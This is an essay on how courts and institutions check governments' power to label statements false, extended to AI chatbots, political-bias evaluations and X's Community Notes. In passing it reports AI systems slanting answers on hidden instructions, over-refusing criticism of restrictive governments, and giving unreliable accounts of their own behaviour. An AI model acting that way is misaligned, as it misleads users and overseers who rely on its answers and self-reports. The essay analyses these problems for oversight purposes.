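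Breyer came closest to addressing selective prosecution. He warned that a government could prosecute a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero and ignore the same lie from members of other groups. A harm requirement makes that less likely because it reduces the number of statements a prosecutor can choose from, but it doesn't require the prosecutor to treat the remaining ones equally. Congress passed a new Act in 2013 that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit.

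Patel declined to rely on *Alvarez* in the Indian case because India's constitution, unlike the American one, lists permitted restrictions on speech. But he agreed with the reasoning about self-censorship in *New York Times v. Sullivan*.

### France: a ruling within 48 hours

Under France's election law of December 2018, a judge has to decide before a platform removes anything. The law applies during the three months before the month of a national or European election, and in that month until the vote. It covers false or misleading claims of fact that could distort the result and are being spread online deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, such as networks of fake accounts. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest in the matter can ask a judge to stop the spread. The judge and any appeal court each have 48 hours to rule.

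The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, allowed the procedure only on a narrow reading. Both the falsity of the claim and the risk to the election must be manifest, and it must be possible to show objectively that the claim is false. The law does not cover opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies or simple exaggerations.

The first case under France's 2018 law against the manipulation of information challenged a minister's statement. On 1 May 2019 Christophe Castaner, the interior minister, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and its staff. Protesters had in fact entered the grounds during clashes with police. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the Paris court to make Twitter remove the tweet before that month's European election. The judge refused on 17 May because the tweet,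 though exaggerated, had some connection to real events, and nothing showed that anyone had spread it artificially.

For years afterwards, that remained the only well-known ruling under the procedure. Having so few rulings is partly a success, because the Council's narrow reading kept judges out of arguments over wording. But the law also does little about falsehoods, because a judge can act only when a claim is blatantly false and has been spread artificially and on a massive scale. Many misleading campaign claims, like Castaner's, don't meet that test.

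Of the countries discussed here, France lets the widest range of people choose which statements are challenged. An opposition politician can bring a minister's words before a judge, which nobody can do under Singapore's POFMA. But parties with more money and lawyers can bring more cases, and the judge cannot act on a falsehood unless someone complains.

### What an appeal is worth in the last days of a campaign

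Under India's rules, a platform that an official orders at noon on a Friday to remove an accurate post must do so by three o'clock that afternoon. If an election were being held that Sunday, and the author learned of the order at once and could use a procedure as fast as France's, the judge would have until Sunday afternoon to rule, when voting would be nearly over. A further appeal could last until Tuesday. The French procedure is for getting material taken down, so even in France the author would need another route to get the post restored.

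Whether a government's labels take effect while a court reviews them matters more than how soon the court rules. Kamra's first case took about seventeen months, from April 2023 to September 2024, but no platform had to act on the fact-check unit's verdicts in that time. The government promised not to start the unit and extended the promise on 11 occasions, according to the Supreme Court of India (2024). JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024) reports that the government set up the unit on 20 March 2024 and the Supreme Court halted it the next day. The Singapore Democratic Party waited longer for a ruling, and the minister's notices stayed on its posts throughout, including during an election.

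Governments reply that courts are too slow to deal with online falsehoods. A rumour can reach most of its readers within a day, and the French ruling on Castaner's tweet came 16 days after he posted it. The objection is serious because a judge who needs two days to hear both sides can't help on the eve of a vote, and a false report that a polling station has closed does all its harm in an afternoon.

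But the number of orders is often smaller than the objection implies. India's 2,300 blocking orders in a year come to about six a day. Some list several items and some would need urgent attention, but judges in many countries already handle urgent search warrant requests at night. Quick review by a judge isn't necessarily fair, though, since the Delhi judge dealt with the badminton petition quickly by not hearing from the publishers.

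Governments also have a better case for ordering a correction notice without first going to a judge than for ordering a removal that way, because readers can still see the corrected statement and assess it. One compromise would let an official act at once but make the order lapse after 48 hours unless a judge confirmed it. The government would then have to bring the case and produce its evidence, whereas POFMA leaves both to the speaker. An official could still time an order for the last two days of a campaign, so the law would need a shorter limit or no removal power during that period.

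### An order to change a model's answer

All of these limits were developed for people who publish statements, and they would fit an order to an AI developer less well. Suppose a country changes its definition of unemployment halfway through a government's term. The rate rose from 6.0% to 6.4% on the old definition and fell from 5.4% to 5.1% on the new one. A chatbot tells users that unemployment rose, citing an economist who uses the old figures. Five days before an election, the finance minister orders the developer to make it tell users that unemployment fell.

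The order would probably fail under the Bombay court's reasoning, since the minister would be judging a claim about the minister's own record. It would also fail the French test, because an answer based on one of two reasonable definitions is not manifestly false. A judge applying the international test would ask which listed aim the order served, and reassuring voters about the government is not on the list. Even if the order served a listed aim, the minister would have to explain why having the model give both figures would not be enough.

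Requiring proof of knowledge and harm would help less. A model has no motive to deceive, so a court would have to look at what the developer knew, and the developer would know from the minister's letter that the government considered the answer false. Harm would also be hard to trace because the chatbot answers one person at a time. None of the tests would stop the minister from ignoring another chatbot that wrongly said crime had fallen.

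The developer would have the clearest right to challenge the order. An American developer could argue that the order was unlawful coercion. The US Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But the developer may also have the least reason to bring a challenge. Patel's argument about platforms applies more strongly here, since a developer could comply by adding a sentence to the system prompt, without removing any user's post.

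The economist has more reason to object, but the order does not name them and their article remains online. A court might also say that nobody has a right to have a chatbot cite their work. Users who knew about the order could argue that it interferes with their right to receive information, which the international treaty protects. Opposition parties would have the strongest motive and the money to sue, but in many countries they would first have to show that the order had injured them directly.

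An informal request would be even harder to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social media companies had removed or demoted sued American officials who had urged the companies to act against misinformation. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs could not bring the case because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. The economist would face the same difficulty if the minister telephoned the developer instead of signing an order, and would also have to find out about the call.

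## Limits on AI developers, and ways to spread the power

If a minister or a developer removes an economist's figures from a chatbot's answers, the economist may never find out. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the instructions they give their models, letting outsiders test the models and showing users the evidence behind an answer. They can also let other people help decide what counts as false, as X does with Community Notes.

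### Publishing the instructions

Publishing system prompts, as campaign groups proposed to the FTC, would expose instructions such as Grok's to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. This takes little effort, but it also helps people who want to get around the rules. It would not have revealed Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions, because no instruction told it to do so.

A developer that wants to hide a slant can also train it into the model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company has trained into Claude since early 2024. One is to answer political questions so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". A critic can dispute these aims but can't see how much weight they had in training, or which traits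 the company left off the list.

Dated records make disclosure more useful because they let outsiders link a change in a model's answers to a change in its instructions, as reporters did with Grok. Anthropic's page about bias has a change log, which records that the company corrected one of Claude's scores from 28% to 35% eleven days after publication. But a log can record only changes that staff know about, and OpenAI took more than three weeks to disclose that it had accidentally shortened ChatGPT's reasoning in January 2026.

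### Reporting government demands

After its 2026 test of which leaders AI models will criticise, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies report government requests that affect a model's answers, from training to release and afterwards. It also asked them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or changed an answer, naming the country and the restriction.

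Google, Meta and X already publish information about governments' requests to remove content. In 2024 Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because of such a request, after its Oversight Board recommended it. Some platforms also block a post only in the country that objects to it. An AI company could similarly apply Thai law only to users in Thailand.

The notice would have to come from the company's records, because a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. When the Board, working from Australia, asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the King of Thailand, the model replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting the monarch. This reply doesn't show that Google ever decided to apply Thai law abroad, though it reads like the notice the Board wants. The model may have learned the refusal from its training text. In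 that case there would be no request to report, and the company would find the problem only by testing for it, which the Board also recommends.

Governments could defeat the reporting rule by forbidding disclosure, and a company that fears losing a market might not resist. The Board also has no power over most of these companies. Its rulings on posts bind only Meta, and even Meta only has to respond to its policy advice. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board's suggestions on AI models are less detailed than the ones it usually gives Meta.

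The FTC's 2026 draft would require companies to disclose their own hidden steering, but it barely addresses foreign censorship that reaches a model by accident. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) called the FTC's premise about scheming businesses speculative but saw the Board's evidence as a sign of a real problem.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Tests can find a slant in a model that no document mentions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged versions refer to "racist border militarization" or an invasion.

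GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

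OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses could amount to 1% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, so it would miss bias in the choice of sources.

Anthropic tests whether a model answers requests equally well for opposing political sides. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one for an essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

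| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

The comparison isn't quite equal because Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look neutral, since it published the test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

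### Why the tests need an outside judge

In both tests a developer wrote the questions, set the standard and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual gradings and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This is evidence that AI graders are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right, because models often share errors.

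The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed partly over what even-handedness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the largest gap between their scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only said the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems better, but Llama's 66% score depends on it, and Anthropic, which chose it, competes with Meta.

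Outside tests have given less flattering results. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. Having users judge the answers avoids the developer's conflict of interest, but users can see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

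Anthropic and the Oversight Board both tested the September 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board called Claude Sonnet 4. The model refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, but 59% of the Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments. Anthropic used its own system prompt and asked mostly about American politics, which may explain much of the difference. Both results can be accurate, but a customer who saw only Anthropic's would not expect the model to refuse so many of the Board's requests.

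Comparing a model's responses to paired requests would have missed the change in Grok's answers on political violence, even with a fair judge. A model could score perfectly by writing equally good essays, one arguing that the left is more violent and one arguing that the right is, and still switch from counting deaths to counting incidents when a user asked directly which side is more violent. Finding this would take repeated direct questions, as in the *New York Times* test of Grok.

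An independent auditor could choose the questions and keep some of them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. But outsiders then couldn't check the auditor's work, and auditors make mistakes too. The Oversight Board wrote that Gemini 3 Flash had refused no requests for critical material, but one of the Board's own tables shows the model refusing 25% of those about Taiwan. An auditor could deal with both problems by publishing each set of questions and answers after using it. US agencies can already ask vendors for bias tests, so a developer with a poor score could lose a contract, and the auditor would itself become a labelling authority.

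### Sources, uncertainty and false balance

A developer can also help users judge answers for themselves by having the model cite its sources and state how sure it is. The Pew finding on AI summaries suggests that few users will follow the links, but journalists and researchers who do can alert others to errors.

Standards of truthfulness are harder to apply when the answer is uncertain. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), an early proposal for holding AI systems to such standards, uses the example of whether minimum wages reduce employment. It suggests penalising a model that flatly asserts either answer, but allowing it to favour one if it adds that many people disagree. A model could also report the results of surveys of economists, which are easier to verify than the effect of minimum wages on employment.

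They saw that this could lead to caveats on every statement, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service. They answered that users would prefer models that avoid needless caveats. This is plausible for recipes and train times, but on politics, a developer that fears complaints from both sides has a reason to hedge everything.

Hedging can also create false balance, the impression that two positions have similar support when they don't. Evans and colleagues would let a model say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They suggested that a standard might require models to state the consensus whenever they contradict it. A model discussing vaccines and autism would then have to mention the study of 657,000 children and the weight of scientific opinion, and couldn't merely say that some people see a link and others don't.

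Anthropic's test scores models on even-handedness and on how often they acknowledge opposing views with words like "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. A higher score is good on abortion policy, but a model could also raise its score by adding "however" to a sentence about the shape of the Earth. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models for several perspectives only on questions that are really open, but each company has to decide which questions those are.

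Users can uncover what a model has omitted by asking follow-up questions. Evans and colleagues suggested asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. If a truthful model had described political violence only by the number of incidents, it should then mention the deaths. This works only if users suspect that something is missing and the developer hasn't trained the model to deny it.

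### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes takes the verdict away from X's staff, at least in form. Contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the algorithm that decides which notes everyone sees. It doesn't count a majority, because the larger political camp would then win every dispute. It predicts each rating with this formula:

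predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The algorithm uses past ratings to place the rater and the note on a scale, at f_u and f_n, so the product of these values is positive when both are on the same side. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

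The algorithm chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 times the square of i_n, which represents the note's helpfulness, but only 0.03 times the square of f_n, which represents its viewpoint. The algorithm therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and attributes the rest to the note's helpfulness.

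Suppose ten people rate each of two notes. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each has a fixed position of +1 or −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 | 8 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 not helpful |
| Raters at −1 | 2 not helpful | 3 helpful, 2 not helpful |
| Share rating it helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note's position (f_n) | 0.51 | 0.10 |
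| Helpfulness (i_n) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the formula predicts ratings of 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.51 = 0.96 from raters at +1 and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.51 = −0.06 from raters at −1, close to the real ratings of 1 and 0. The raters' positions explain most of Note A's support, so its helpfulness stays low. Note B is less popular but has support on both sides.

The rule protects a minority from the majority's corrections, but it measures agreement, not truth, so X will show a false note that both sides believe and withhold a true one that one side rejects. Most notes never get a verdict. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of them, 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The notes that do pass seem to be accurate. A study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines,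 cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that 97% were entirely accurate.

### What X still controls

X sets the threshold, and small changes to it affect which notes appear. At 0.25 X would show Note A as well, and at 0.45 it would show neither note. Outsiders could not reverse such a change, but they could detect it even if X hid it, because X publishes its code and its ratings data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, and 99.7% of its results matched the status that X had given each note.

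Other platforms offer less protection than X. Meta's *Community Notes* states that the community, not Meta, decides what gets written and rated. But according to Indicator, Meta and TikTok copied X's programme without its open data, so outsiders can't rerun their decisions as they can X's.

X also decides how the algorithm measures disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the algorithm places everyone on a single line partly "to avoid overfitting"; a more complex model might mistake noise for a pattern. On a single line, raters who differ in their general politics could count as opposing sides even if they share a prejudice against a third group.

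X's rules for contributors may reduce the variety of views that the algorithm needs. In September 2022 it began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the final verdict, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before writing notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the majority. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes. Musk bought the company that October, which could explain some of the change, though contributors who had joined before the rule shifted more than newcomers did. The paper proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are, so that consistent dissenters keep their influence.

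Organised groups can also affect which notes are rated helpful. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked them to vote down a note, which lost its "helpful" status about a day later. X has added defences since Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated accounts could imitate agreement between opposing sides.

### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. Soon afterwards, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the visible notes each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In June 2026 one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. X's team runs the Community Writer using two versions of Grok, one trained on notes that raters had found helpful.

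People still decide which Community Notes appear on X. An AI writer has to pass quality checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on how raters judge its notes. It can submit 50 notes a day if 10% succeed and 500 if 20% do. Human notes with enough ratings succeed 10.4% of the time, so an AI writer has to do better than people to submit notes on a large scale. The Community Writer follows the same rules, and X has published its code and prompts.

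Raters can reject a slanted note, but they can't rate one that nobody has written. If the Community Writer tended to decline to write notes on posts that favoured Musk, raters would see nothing wrong, and only volunteers could write the missing notes. Volunteers proposed no note on 42% of the posts that ended up with a visible one, though they were the only ones to propose notes on another 30%.

Indicator argued that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes. Control was already concentrated before the bots arrived, as the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024, according to Indicator.

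### Competing and open-weight models

Competition exposes a slant when rival models answer differently. In the Oversight Board's test, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no opinions about China's authorities were favourable, compared with 2% of Grok 4 Fast's. A user who asked both would know that at least one was slanted. Comparing answers helps less when the models have learned the same error from similar training text.

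Customers may not reward truthful models. Evans and colleagues compared the market for truthful AI with the market for honest companies. Customers presumably prefer companies that don't take bribes, yet corruption persists in many countries.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. xAI changed Grok overnight, but a developer can't do that to a copy someone else is running. Researchers can also retrain the model to see what causes its answers, as they did with Llama in a study of state media.

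Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself remove its slant. All three open-weight models in the Board's test, two from DeepSeek and one from Meta, refused to criticize restrictive governments far more often than permissive ones. Open weights let others try to remove the slant, but whoever retrains the model then decides what the new version treats as true. A government can retrain a copy as easily as a university can, and the original developer can't recall a copy that turns out to be faulty.

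### Judging whether an AI system is truthful

Evans and colleagues proposed institutions to judge AI systems directly. Courts usually ask whether a liar meant to deceive, but that test is hard to apply to a model, and tracing the harm from each false answer would be expensive. Evans and colleagues therefore suggested a standard of "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that current AI systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A judge would ask whether the statement was probably false, and then whether a good system could have known. If an accident closed a bridge and nobody had reported it an hour later, a chatbot that said the bridge was open would be wrong but not negligent.

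Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints afterwards. The developer could present evidence, and in at least some cases the adjudicator would publish detailed reasons. Many rulings would stay provisional, and the adjudicator could reverse a penalty if the statement proved true. These are better protections than The Online Citizen had when a minister ordered it to publish corrections. But Grok's answers about deaths and incidents could both be true, so a complaint about switching from one to the other would probably fail.

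Evans and colleagues warn that a governing party might capture the system by appointing sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then become precedents or training material for the AI systems that help to judge later cases. A few bad rulings could therefore affect decisions long after those judges had left. Evans and colleagues wanted judges to rely more on outside evidence than on precedent, and suggested decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

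They were less sure about having several judging bodies, because that makes it harder to control all of them but easier to capture at least one. Suppose each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that three or more are is less than 1%. So five bodies are safer than one if a ruling needs a majority, and more dangerous if any one of them can block a statement. If the same minister appoints all five, the chances aren't independent and the protection mostly disappears.

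Some of these worries have become more concrete since 2021. Community Notes is the nearest working example of a decentralised judge, and its raters seem to have drifted towards the majority without anyone capturing it. The Community Writer learns from notes that earlier raters liked, which could lock in their preferences much as Evans and colleagues feared. They also thought capture would do limited harm because the rules would leave human speech alone, but that is less reassuring now that so many people ask chatbots what is true.

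Their most practical safeguard is to let a model state almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and to treat a ban on even a caveated statement as a warning sign. In early 2021, when Facebook was removing the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, a chatbot following this rule could have described the theory and added that most health authorities rejected it. Anyone can test for such a ban by asking a model for the dissenting view. The test would not catch a model that gives the view on request but never mentions it to users who don't know to ask.
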